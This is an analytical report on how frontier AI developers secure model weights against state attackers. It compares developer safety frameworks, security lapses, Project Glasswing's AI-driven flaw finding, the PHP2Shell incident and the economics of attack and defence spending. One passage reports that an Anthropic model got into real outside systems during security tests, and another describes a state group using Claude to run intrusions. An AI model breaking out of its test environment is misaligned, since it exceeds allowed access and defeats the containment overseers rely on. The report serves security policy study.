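OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties security to two levels of model capability, High and Critical, and does not use RAND's levels. If a model reaches Critical, or OpenAI expects it to, the framework requires additional safeguards during development, even if the company never releases the model. This is stronger than requiring safeguards only at release, because a thief can steal an unreleased model too.

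According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the framework's details about the additional measures are vague or missing, and some internal models may never go through the tests that would classify them as Critical. For example, developers keep versions without safety limits for their own research. Such a version could be more useful to a thief than the public model, even though its underlying abilities are the same.

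Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give substantial help with mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. The company presents these as recommendations for the whole industry. It says one developer's precautions do much less good if others do not take them.

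The promises are hard to rank because OpenAI has not published a security level that an outsider could check, while Google DeepMind's levels are specific but conditional. Neither company promises SL5.

### Anthropic's 2026 policy and collective action

Anthropic moved to a similar position in February 2026, when it rewrote its scaling policy, which sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

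Anthropic mentions SL4 only in its recommendations for the industry. It thinks developers would probably need roughly that level of security in two cases: when a model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and when AI can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of leading research teams. In its own plan, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 in the first case. In the second, it promises research projects, monitoring, tests and public reports, but no particular level of security.

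The recommendation is also weaker than it looks. For automated research, the policy calls for a strong argument that even users backed by "top-tier states" will not become much more dangerous by stealing a model. A model that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for an OC5 operation, but RAND designed SL4 to stop operations only up to OC4. The policy partly accounts for this by tying the required level to the strongest attackers that have not joined an international safety regime.

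Anthropic justifies the split by arguing that safety is a collective action problem. If one developer paused development to improve its protections while others continued, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moves. The careful developer would also lose its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models.

To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose three developers have equally capable models, and a state has a 30% chance of stealing each one in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the state has a 66% chance of getting at least one model. If only Anthropic improves its security and cuts its risk to 5%, the state's chance falls to 53%. If all three do so, it falls to 14%. The benefit of acting alone would be even smaller if the state responded by concentrating on the other two developers.

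The argument depends on the models being interchangeable. If one developer has a clear lead, a state cannot steal a comparable model elsewhere, so that developer's security matters much more. Anthropic accepts this and promises that if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic promises to match their protections, delaying development if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a better measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay development.

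The collective action argument also seems weaker for security than for a complete pause. A developer can improve its security while continuing to train models. The work costs money and slows researchers down, but it need not stop the company from competing.

### The critics' reply

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the rewritten policy binds Anthropic to almost nothing, because the company decides for itself whether its argument for safety is strong and can change the policy. He also finds the policy contradictory, since its industry recommendations describe what would keep the risk low, and a company that does less is by its own account not doing enough. He adds that the promises about competitors leave out the case he considers most likely, in which Anthropic has no significant lead and a strong rival has weaker protections.

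Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, agree that Anthropic weakened its commitments on future security. Under the old policy, the company started from a high standard and could lower it if competitors did not have similar protections. Now it starts from a lower standard and raises it if competitors have similar protections or if it has a clear lead. But they note that the old commitment already had an escape clause in a footnote, and that Anthropic kept its existing protections. They came to see the new policy more favourably than they had at first, because they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

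Both pieces discuss version 3.0. Later revisions added some oversight, such as allowing the trust that helps govern Anthropic to request an outside review, but none made SL4 a commitment. Under version 3.4, the complete risk reports must go to at least 200 employees, about 4% of the staff, rather than to everyone with regular clearance, as before. This makes leaks less likely but leaves fewer people able to object.

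The critics are right that Anthropic has lowered its future security standards. It is less clear how much protection it gave up, because it might not have kept to the old policy once doing so became expensive. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, which would help with both problems. A company can meet such a commitment whatever its rivals do, and outsiders could check it. The current policy makes one official responsible for ensuring "sufficient resources" but sets no minimum.

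### How far the "moonshot" projects have got

The most ambitious promise in the policy is to complete "moonshot" research projects on unprecedented security against the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic tracks these projects in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it calls ambitious but not binding. Anthropic had begun two of them by April 2026. One tests how it would work under extreme security, including isolated networks. The other aims to verify that a model's answers come from the intended weights, which would reveal some kinds of tampering.

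In May Anthropic postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September because it had moved the resources to more ordinary improvements across the company. Anthropic had so much cash that the delay suggests a shortage of suitable people rather than money. After early discussions, it also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

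By 19 October Anthropic believed it had broadly achieved both goals. It had built a prototype of its main workflows under strict security and was running real tasks in it to measure how much productivity was lost. It had not given the same attention to physical security. It planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon, which fits RAND's August 2026 conclusion that running models this way is easier to secure than training them. The second project had produced a working prototype, and during it Anthropic began signing all internal traffic that carries its models' output. The signatures had revealed one rare, harmless fault.

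These experiments are useful, but a prototype does not protect the weights in daily use. Anthropic aims to complete only "a strong majority" of the improvements in its wider hardening programme by the target date of 1 July 2027. In October it added goals for the physical security of its data centres, since it is building more of its own. But it thinks it plausible that its models could automate the work of top research teams as early as the beginning of 2027, so they could become much more valuable to a state several months before the company finishes strengthening its defences.

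A separate project may partly close the gap in ASL-3's protection against insiders. By January 2027, Anthropic wants to keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees, intruders or the models themselves. This might not catch a careful spy on the staff, who can copy or memorise information while doing normal work.

### Known security failures

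The known security failures at these developers have mostly been simpler than the attacks RAND describes. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology. According to the New York Times, which reported the breach in July 2024, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that someone had taken the names and email addresses of some of its business users from Mixpanel, a supplier that analysed its website traffic.

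Anthropic had three security lapses in two months in 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Two of them exposed information without an attacker having to break in. In March, a misconfigured website system exposed information about Mythos Preview, a powerful model the company had not yet announced. Later that month, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.

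The third lapse was the most serious. In April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's capabilities. On the same day, an unauthorised group reached the model through access Anthropic had given an outside contractor, which defeated the main purpose of the limited release.

Unauthorized use of a model is less serious than theft of its weights, because the developer can close an account but cannot recall a copy of the weights. The account of the April incident describes access to the model, not theft of its weights. The ASL-3 controls on the weights may therefore have worked as intended but had no bearing on the incident. Those controls limit outgoing data and require two people to approve access to the weights, but neither measure stops someone from querying the model through a contractor's ordinary login.

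Linwei Ding's theft of AI trade secrets from Google better shows what a state might gain. Both he and the Mythos Preview group started with access that a company had granted to someone. Neither case required a zero-day or, as far as is known, much money.

Nolan reports, citing Anthropic's share-offering documents, that one of the company's models got into real systems outside the company during security tests. Nobody had broken into Anthropic, but a developer that cannot reliably keep its own model inside a test environment has reason to doubt some of its other barriers.

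None of these incidents is a known case of a state copying a frontier model's weights. As with Google's record since Aurora, this is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. A state could run a copied model on its own computers without the developer noticing.

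## AI systems as a security resource for defenders and attackers

A state that copied a frontier model could use it to look for flaws in other companies' software, and the developer and its partners can use the original in the same way. Finding a serious flaw used to require scarce experts. AI models can now do some of that work, so a security budget can buy computing time in place of some expert labor. Large technology firms own more computing capacity than any known hacking agency.

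### Computing time instead of experts

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the price of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, as $25 per million tokens it reads and $125 per million it writes. A token is a piece of text a little shorter than a word. If a line of code takes ten tokens, reading a million-line program costs $250. Reading it a thousand times, looking for something different each time, would cost $250,000, slightly less than the $300,000 assumed earlier for an engineer-year. This excludes the cost of what the model writes and of the people who check it. But a firm can buy a thousand readings in days, whereas hiring an expert takes months.

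Alphabet plans capital spending of up to $205 billion in 2026, about 20 times the highest estimate of America's annual offensive hacking budget. Most of the computing capacity this buys will serve customers or train models, but 1% of the plan is still about $2 billion. The large technology firms very likely have more computing capacity than intelligence agencies, but outsiders cannot measure the difference because the size of the agencies' own large data centres is secret.

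Computing time replaces only some of the work of an attack. It is no substitute for bribing an employee or getting a spy hired, which RAND's experts thought were among the methods most likely to work for a top state attacker.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 so that defenders could use its Mythos Preview model before attackers had anything similar. The company judged that only the most skilled people were better than the model at finding and exploiting flaws. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic later added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, a summary of the company's announcement.

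Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. That much cash would pay for about 330 engineer-years at $300,000 each, and it is four times what the NSA set aside in 2013 to buy software flaws. The credits presumably cost Anthropic less than their face value, since Anthropic sets their price.

*Project Glasswing: An initial update* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that after a month the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Even if they had used all the credits by then, each flaw would have cost $10,000 in computing time, less than a quarter of Apple's average bounty. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

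Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

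In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked the results after nearly five months. Anthropic had counted 26,153 findings in open-source code, but its public ledger listed only 202 as fixed, while its dashboard listed 421. Maintainers were only partly responsible for the low total, because most findings had never reached them. Of the roughly 2,500 that had, the ledger listed about 8% as fixed. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells information about software flaws, but he worked from Anthropic's own records.

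In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier also found the small number of repairs strange and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic has a fair reason to withhold them, since describing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. Outsiders can therefore judge the number of repairs much better than the number of discoveries.

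Most of the project's money went to finding flaws. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source organisations, in addition to the $100 million in credits. Maintainers can also use AI to write repairs, but someone who knows the program still has to decide whether a repair is safe.

### Microsoft's flaw-finding and the 123 libraries

Microsoft has built its own flaw-finding systems as part of its Secure Future Initiative. One examines a cloud service's source code together with its login settings, network layout and behaviour while running, looking for combinations of weaknesses that a check of any one layer would miss. Storm-0558 exploited such a combination: an old key that still worked and an email service that accepted the wrong kind of key.

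Microsoft reports that its engineers confirmed more than 90% of the system's findings, so they waste little time on false alarms, which matters when engineers are scarce. But Microsoft does not give the number of findings, and the percentage does not measure how many flaws the system missed.

A more ambitious approach is to prove mathematically that a program lacks certain kinds of flaw. This used to be too expensive for almost all software. The best-known case, a small operating system kernel called seL4, took 20 person-years. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the kernel at 8,700 lines of code and its proof at 200,000. At $300,000 per person-year, the work would cost $6 million, or nearly $700 per line of code.

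In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. Language models suit this task because their mistakes do little harm. A small checking program rejects any invalid proof, and the model tries again (Kleppmann 2025, *Prediction*).

Some of the 123 proofs cover much less than seL4's, so they should not be valued at 123 times its cost. For instance, some show only that single-threaded test programs built from one library cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that proofs could eventually free defenders from racing to repair each new flaw. That may happen for memory errors in widely used code, but a proof does not help when an employee gives away a password or when a rule was wrong from the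 start.

### What is known about attackers

Cyber Command requested $138 million for AI in fiscal 2027, up from $5 million. The larger sum is about 1.8% of the Pentagon's request for cyberspace operations, and would pay for defence, intelligence and training as well as offence. For offence, the command wants AI to help it choose targets and plan missions faster. Breaking Defense reports that the command expects the funding to fall to $50 million in 2029 and $47 million in 2030. The command may expect the systems to cost more to set up than to run, or it may plan to pay for their use from other accounts. The NSA's spending on AI is secret.

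State hackers have also used commercial models. In January 2025 Google reported that government-backed groups from several countries, including China, Iran and North Korea, were using its Gemini models mainly for research, writing and help with code. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a more serious case, in which a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. The group broke into only a few of them, and some of the successes in Claude's output were false, so the hackers had to check its results.

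The evidence from 2026 is less clear about who was responsible. In October the security company Dream found traces of what it called an apparently Chinese, AI-assisted campaign that had taken over 25 servers, some of them in an environment linked to the US government. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports 24 firewalls instead of 25 servers. Even if the campaign was Chinese, the state may not have directed it, since the contractor i-Soon has carried out break-ins on its own initiative.

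### A data centre with 7% of the capacity

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The comparison suggests that Chinese developers have much less capacity to train the strongest models or serve them to many users.

The estimate is less informative about hacking because it compares two sites, not two countries, and China can divide its hacking work among many sites. Hacking also needs far less computing power than training a frontier model. To take an invented figure, if the larger site could run a million copies of a model at once, the smaller one could run 70,000, more than three times the low estimate of China's human hackers. A small share of a very large capacity may therefore be enough for an intelligence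 service.

The group that used Claude in 2025 relied on an American company's data centre, so it did not need a Chinese one. A state limited to weaker models at home therefore has a reason to open accounts under false names or steal model weights. How much the United States benefits from its lead in computing depends partly on how well developers prevent both.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

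Two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, show how long a fix can take even when defenders find the problem first. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run programs on a server without logging in. The table draws on *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026), and statements by Amazon and others collected in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026).

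| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August | A researcher at Calif reports the flaws to PHP | 0 |
| 17 October | Someone tries to exploit them on one of Amazon's decoy servers | 67 |
| 21 October | PHP releases fixes | 71 |
| 25 October | Dream finds traces of the campaign against 25 servers | 75 |
| By 19 November | PHP fixes seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete October fix | 100 |

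The defenders were at least 67 days ahead of the first known attempt, but the repair took 71 days. The difficulty was in fixing the flaws rather than finding them. An outside audit had pointed to one of them in 2024, but nobody then knew how to use it to take over a server, and every possible repair risked breaking other software or slowing it down. The few developers who understood that part of PHP had many other duties, and work on a fix stopped and restarted for months. Microsoft had put off replacing its old signing keys for a similar reason.

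AI reviews ended the delay by making the danger clear. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits also found the flaws, so several teams were looking in the same place. AI had also added to the workload. *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* (Barron, 2026) describes an influx of reports, many of them useful but not about security flaws. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, team member Daubois (2026) describes PHP's security team as a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time.

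Details of the flaws leaked before the official fix was released. Calif mistakenly published a video that revealed further details, and Chainguard, a software distributor, released the corrected version early. Attackers could study that version to locate the flaws while most users were still waiting for it. Amazon saw the first of several exploit attempts that day about 12 hours before the official release. It does not know how whoever was behind the 17 October attempt had learned of the flaws.

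The damage was smaller than many had feared. By 28 October, GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) had counted more than 209,000 attempts on its decoy servers and two successes. One explanation is that the attack works much better on a quiet test machine than on a busy server. However, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that Trail of Bits had an unreleased exploit, which its chief executive said worked on ordinary servers under load. A state with a similar exploit would use it quietly against a few targets, so the absence of mass attacks is little evidence that a foreign ministry is safe.

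The October fixes cover only PHP 8.2 and later, and Cisco's researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive them.

### Who gains from AI?

Companies that own their code and run it themselves are the most likely to benefit. They can give a model the source code, which outsiders often lack, and install fixes without waiting for customers. In three weeks, businesses used another Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code, whereas volunteers had fixed only 75 of the serious open-source flaws reported to them. In August 2026, more than 100 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, called for faster work on defence while a "defenders' window" remained open, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

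The advantage of early access may not last, since Anthropic expected many companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview soon. The advantage is also mainly over foreign states. Anthropic has discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials, and the NSA may get access as early as many defenders do through its role in testing new models.

Attackers do not have to wait for a maintainer's agreement or test whether a repair breaks a customer's website. State hackers may need their superiors' permission, but they don't need permission from anyone who depends on the software. Attackers can also learn about flaws from the repairs. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) describes a flaw in the website software WordPress that attackers began exploiting about an hour and a half after WordPress's makers released the fix. Trey Ford of Bugcrowd,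 quoted in CRN's *Anthropic-OpenAI Race Obscures The Real Cybersecurity Breakdown*, argued that the bottleneck "was never the AI model" but the human work of repair.

AI threatens one of the attackers' main assets, the stockpile of zero-days. When several teams find the same flaw within months, as they did with PHP, a state that has been saving it may lose it before using it. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. A state can respond by using its zero-days sooner or by finding new ones faster, and AI helps with the second. The loss will probably be greatest for exploits against cloud services and up-to-date phones, where fixes reach users quickly. An exploit for a server that nobody updates stays useful even after many defenders know about it.

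## Comparing the cases: does the larger budget win?

Going by published totals, the largest technology firms spend about as much on security as large states spend on offensive hacking. The table compares the main figures, with confidence grades for how well each one measures a firm's defence or a state's offence. Microsoft certainly pledged $20 billion over five years, for example, but that is a poor measure of what it spends on keeping states out.

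| Actor | Amount or headcount | Year | What it counts | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $4 billion a year | 2021–2026 | Pledge, largely for products | Low |
| Microsoft | About 31,000 engineer-years | 2023–2025 | Secure Future Initiative, including some ordinary engineering | Low |
| Google | $2 billion a year | 2021–2026 | Pledge with no breakdown | Low |
| Apple | More than $35 million in total | 2020–2025 | Bug bounties only | High, but for a tiny part of its spending |
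| Anthropic | $140–530 million a year | 2026 | Estimated cost of security staff | Low |
| OpenAI | $140 million–$1 billion a year | 2025 | Assumed share of revenue | Very low |
| Google DeepMind | No figure | – | Part of Alphabet's accounts | – |
| United States | $2–10 billion a year | 2024–2027 | Estimated offence, military and intelligence | Medium to low |
| China | $1–9 billion a year, 20,000–175,000 people | 2017–2023 | Estimated from headcounts | Low |
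| Britain | $0.4–0.7 billion a year | 2021 plans | National Cyber Force only | Low |
| North Korea | $0.1–0.8 billion a year | 2015 | Estimated from a defector's percentage and a headcount | Low |
| Russia | $0.1–1 billion a year | 2017 | One outside estimate, widened | Very low |
| One OC5 operation | Up to $1 billion over several years | 2024 | RAND's planning threshold | Not a measurement |

### Which ratios hold up

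The comparison between Microsoft and the Pentagon depends heavily on the year. RAND puts the Pentagon's 2020 budget for cyber operations at at least $3.7 billion, slightly below the $4 billion a year that Microsoft pledged in 2021. The Pentagon has since requested $5.4 billion for 2026 and $7.7 billion for 2027. Microsoft's annual pledge is 74% of the first request and 52% of the second.

Both totals include spending that doesn't belong in the comparison, and estimating the relevant shares makes the ratio less certain. Suppose Microsoft's own defence took between a quarter and half of the pledge, and offence takes between a quarter and three quarters of the 2026 request. Microsoft would then be spending between 0.25 and 1.5 times the amount requested for offence. The figures can't show which side spends more, even before adding the intelligence agencies' budgets.

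Anthropic's estimated security staff costs are 0.56 to 2.1 times the $250 million a year of an OC5 operation, so again either side could be spending more. But if only a fifth of the staff's work protects the model weights, the state's budget is 2.4 to 8.9 times what Anthropic spends on protecting them. Even at the highest estimate of Anthropic's costs, the state spends more unless nearly half of the staff's work protects the weights. This result is fairly robust, provided that a state would spend RAND's maximum.

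A comparison with North Korea is sounder. Microsoft put the cost of securing its own systems at about $1 billion in 2020, which is between 1.25 and ten times North Korea's estimated hacking budget, and Microsoft's spending has almost certainly grown since. But a state that cannot afford to attack the best-defended company can still attack a weaker one, and North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025.

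### One target against many systems

A firm has to spread its security budget over everything an attacker might use, while the attacker can concentrate on a single target. Suppose a firm spends $1 billion a year on protecting 200 systems, an average of $5 million each, and a state spends $50 million on breaking into one of them. The firm's total budget is 20 times the state's, but the state spends ten times as much as the firm on the system it attacks. Matching the state on every system would cost the firm $10 billion a year.

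The firm is better protected than this average suggests because some of its defences are shared. If $600 million of its budget pays for login systems and monitoring that protect everything, an intruder faces those defences as well as the ones bought with the $2 million left for each system. However, a failure in a shared defence exposes everything behind it. Storm-0558 needed only one signing key and one software flaw to get past the login protection of essentially every Exchange Online mailbox.

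The number of ways in can matter more than the quality of each defence. If a company has 20 independent weak points and stops 95% of attacks on each, an attacker who tries all of them still has a 64% chance of getting in. To reduce that chance to 10%, the company would have to stop about 99.5% of attacks at every point. Closing half of the weak points would reduce it to 40% without any improvement to the rest.

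This is why SL3, RAND's level for resisting criminal groups and insiders, focuses mainly on removing possible ways into a system. Apple's Lockdown Mode and Microsoft's removal of unused tenants do the same. RAND also notes that strong protection against one category of attack does nothing against the others, and that some attack tools are very cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

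Concentration doesn't always favour the attacker, because stealing data usually takes several steps and the defender may need to notice only one of them. The State Department detected Storm-0558 with a single alert, after the hackers had got past Microsoft's login system.

### What one more attack costs

A state's hacking budget pays for staff, tools and infrastructure that it can use many times. The average cost of an operation is therefore:

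*cost per operation = F/N + m*

Here F is the cost of building and maintaining the capability, N is the number of operations that share it, and m is the extra (marginal) cost of each operation. Suppose F is $500 million a year and m is $1 million. The average cost per operation is then $51 million with ten operations a year, $6 million with 100, and $2 million with 500, while the marginal cost stays at $1 million.

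RAND argues that a state's marginal cost of attacking a system is "much lower" than the full price of buying a way in, because the state already has the tools. It therefore considers the full price, such as $500,000 for a flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser, a misleading measure of security against states, though people often use it. A state that used the $500,000 flaw against 50 targets, at an extra $5,000 each, would pay an average of $15,000 per target but only $5,000 for the next one.

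Defenders can also use this formula to see how to make attacks less worthwhile. If the average target is worth V to the state, building the capability pays off only when N × (V − m) is greater than F. With 100 targets worth $8 million each and an extra cost of $1 million per operation, the state gains $700 million from a capability that cost $500 million to build. If defenders discover its tools after 50 operations, it gains only $350 million. If they instead raise the extra cost of each operation to $3.5 million, it gains $450 million. Both gains are less than the $500 million it spent, so the state would have been better off not building the capability.

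Fast repairs reduce N, better monitoring and login security raise m, and protections such as Apple's memory tagging raise F. But a state that has already paid for its capability will keep attacking any target worth more than m. The value states place on intelligence is hard to express in dollars, so a defender can seldom know how high m must be to deter an attack.

Failed attempts raise the cost of a successful attack above the formula's estimate. If one operation in four succeeds, an average cost of $6 million per operation becomes $24 million per success. Outsiders usually hear only about the success, so hacking looks cheaper than it is.

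Spreading costs across operations also helps a state less with its most ambitious ones. RAND describes OC5 attackers as teams that can tailor their research to each target, and much of that work may be useless against other targets. The extra cost of a single attempt to steal a frontier model's weights could therefore be hundreds of millions of dollars, even for a state with everything else in place.

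A state might prefer to make many cheaper attempts. An OC5 operation could cost $250 million in a year, which would pay for 25 OC4 operations at their maximum of $10 million each. If each had a 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, there would be a 72% chance that at least one succeeded. The true chance could be lower, because a failed attempt may alert the defender, or higher, because the attackers may learn from it.

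### What a firm has reason to spend

A company with enough money to match a state may still have good financial reasons not to spend it. The standard model comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. It starts from L, the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks, and v, the chance that an attack succeeds with the existing defences. Without further spending, the expected loss is v × L. Spending an amount z reduces the chance of success from v to S, so the firm gains:

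*net benefit = (v − S) × L − z*

The firm should keep spending until another dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar. Beyond that point, extra security still reduces risk but costs more than it saves.

Gordon and Loeb found that for two broad families of S, the best amount to spend is always below 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. In the first family, S = v/(αz + 1)^β, where α and β measure how much protection each dollar buys. When β is 1, the best spending as a share of expected loss is (x − 1)/x², where x is the square root of αvL. This share peaks at 25%, when x is 2. Higher values of β raise the maximum toward 37%, but for many parameter values the best amount is well below the maximum.

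In the second family, S = v^(αz + 1), protecting very vulnerable information becomes extremely expensive. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, a firm with $400,000 at stake should spend nothing more if the chance of a successful attack is below about 10%, because the information is already safe enough. It should also spend nothing more if the chance is above about 70%, because a reasonable sum would barely help, so a firm may be acting rationally when it neglects its weakest system.

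The 37% result depends on several assumptions:

- There is a single threat, and spending affects only its chance of success.
- Each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before.
- There is no large initial cost to pay before the first improvement.
- The firm cares only about its average result, so it would not pay extra to avoid a small risk of ruin.
- The possible loss is not catastrophic. Gordon and Loeb say that the model is not intended for national assets.

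The ceiling can fail even when these assumptions hold. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed cases that satisfy all the original conditions, yet the best spending approaches 50% of the expected loss. With one technical condition relaxed, it approaches 100%. In the extreme cases, each dollar removes almost the same amount of risk until hardly any is left, so it makes sense to keep spending. Willemson also points out that nobody has shown that any of these formulas describes a real system.

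The assumption about initial costs is especially doubtful for model weights, because a developer has to build an isolated data centre before it benefits from isolation. By Gordon and Loeb's reasoning, an initial cost raises the share of the expected loss that a firm should spend, but if that cost is large enough, the firm does better to spend nothing.

The model is still useful for showing what happens when other people bear most of the loss. Suppose a state is certain to try to steal a developer's weights and has a 50% chance of succeeding. The theft would cost the developer $2 billion and society as a whole, including the developer, $20 billion. Suppose also that the risk follows the first family with β at 1, and that the first $100 million of extra spending halves it.

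| | Developer counts only its own loss | Developer counts society's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the theft succeeds | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Best extra spending | $216 million | $900 million |
| Remaining chance of theft | 16% | 5% |
| Society's remaining expected loss | $3.2 billion | $1 billion |

The developer stops at $216 million, although spending another $684 million would save society about $2.2 billion. That is the right choice for the developer, because most of the saving would go to other people. These numbers are invented. A theft that threatened national security might well count as the kind of catastrophe Gordon and Loeb exclude. In that case society would want to spend more than $900 million, because the more it wants to avoid extreme losses, the more it should spend.

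Other economists have reached similar conclusions. The White House Council of Economic Advisers argued in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that private firms may rationally spend too little on security because an attack on one firm also harms others. A Bank of Canada paper, *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, adds that clients cannot see how much a firm spends on protecting them. Before 2023, for example, Microsoft's customers had no way of knowing that the company had stopped rotating its consumer signing keys. In the paper's model, firms underinvest unless a regulator sets a minimum or makes them bear more of the cost of attacks on their clients.

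### What Stuxnet cost

These arguments suggest that attackers have the advantage. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) found that scholars leaned towards this view but had not reached a consensus.

One of the main challenges to that view is the estimate of Stuxnet's cost in Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017). Stuxnet was a worm, a program that spreads by itself, which the United States and Israel designed to sabotage Iran's nuclear enrichment plant at Natanz. According to Slayton's *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions. On those figures, the attack cost several times as much as the defence, perhaps more than ten times.

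The attackers behind Stuxnet spent most of their money on intelligence, according to Slayton's policy brief *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017). To damage the centrifuges, they had to know how Iranian engineers controlled the pressure inside them. Computers do not generally hold such knowledge, so the attackers needed human spies. Stuxnet had a modest effect, delaying the nuclear programme by less than three months.

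Slayton did not conclude that defenders win. Iran's cheaper defences failed to keep Stuxnet out. Each side valued the nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year, far more than it spent on the attack or the defence, so a cost of a few hundred million dollars was unlikely to deter its leaders. A state that valued a frontier model as highly might also accept a cost of $1 billion.

Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, criticised the estimate, calling Stuxnet a probable outlier and objecting that Slayton had not justified choosing it. Valeriano also thought researchers could estimate success rates from public breaches and war games. Slayton replied that an influential case deserves study even if it isn't typical, that many breaches never become public, and that successful intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts. An organiser of the NSA's annual defence exercise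 had told her that the exercise did not record how many attempts a successful break-in took and was too artificial to be a good source of data.

One case cannot show that attacks usually cost more than defence, and Slayton calls her figures order-of-magnitude estimates. But the case does refute the claim that attack is always cheap. The war games would not have provided the better data that Valeriano hoped for.

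Stuxnet is also an imperfect guide to spying on technology companies. According to Slayton's brief, breaking into information systems is easy and fairly cheap compared with causing physical damage. Stealing model weights means copying files, which doesn't require the knowledge of centrifuges that Stuxnet did. Stuxnet is more relevant if a developer isolates its weights, because Natanz was also cut off from outside networks. That isolation seems to have made the attack much more expensive without preventing it.

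Slayton's more general finding fits the corporate cases better. She attributes most of the attackers' current success to poor management by defenders and to the attackers' simpler goals. Skilled organisations can check for common errors before releasing software, scan their systems continually and use their complete access to those systems, which intruders lack. The Cyber Safety Review Board's account of Microsoft's old signing key describes this kind of poor management.

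### When both sides spend more

The ratio between two budgets can stay the same while the advantage passes from one side to the other. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, showed this with a simple model of zero-days. A system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. The two search independently, and any flaw that the defender finds is useless to the attacker. On average, the attacker ends up with:

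*usable zero-days = A × (1 − D/N)*

The table applies the formula to a system with 1,000 flaws, with the attacker and the defender always making equal efforts.

| Flaws found by each side | Share the defender misses | Usable zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 90 |
| 500 | 50% | 250 |
| 900 | 10% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0 |

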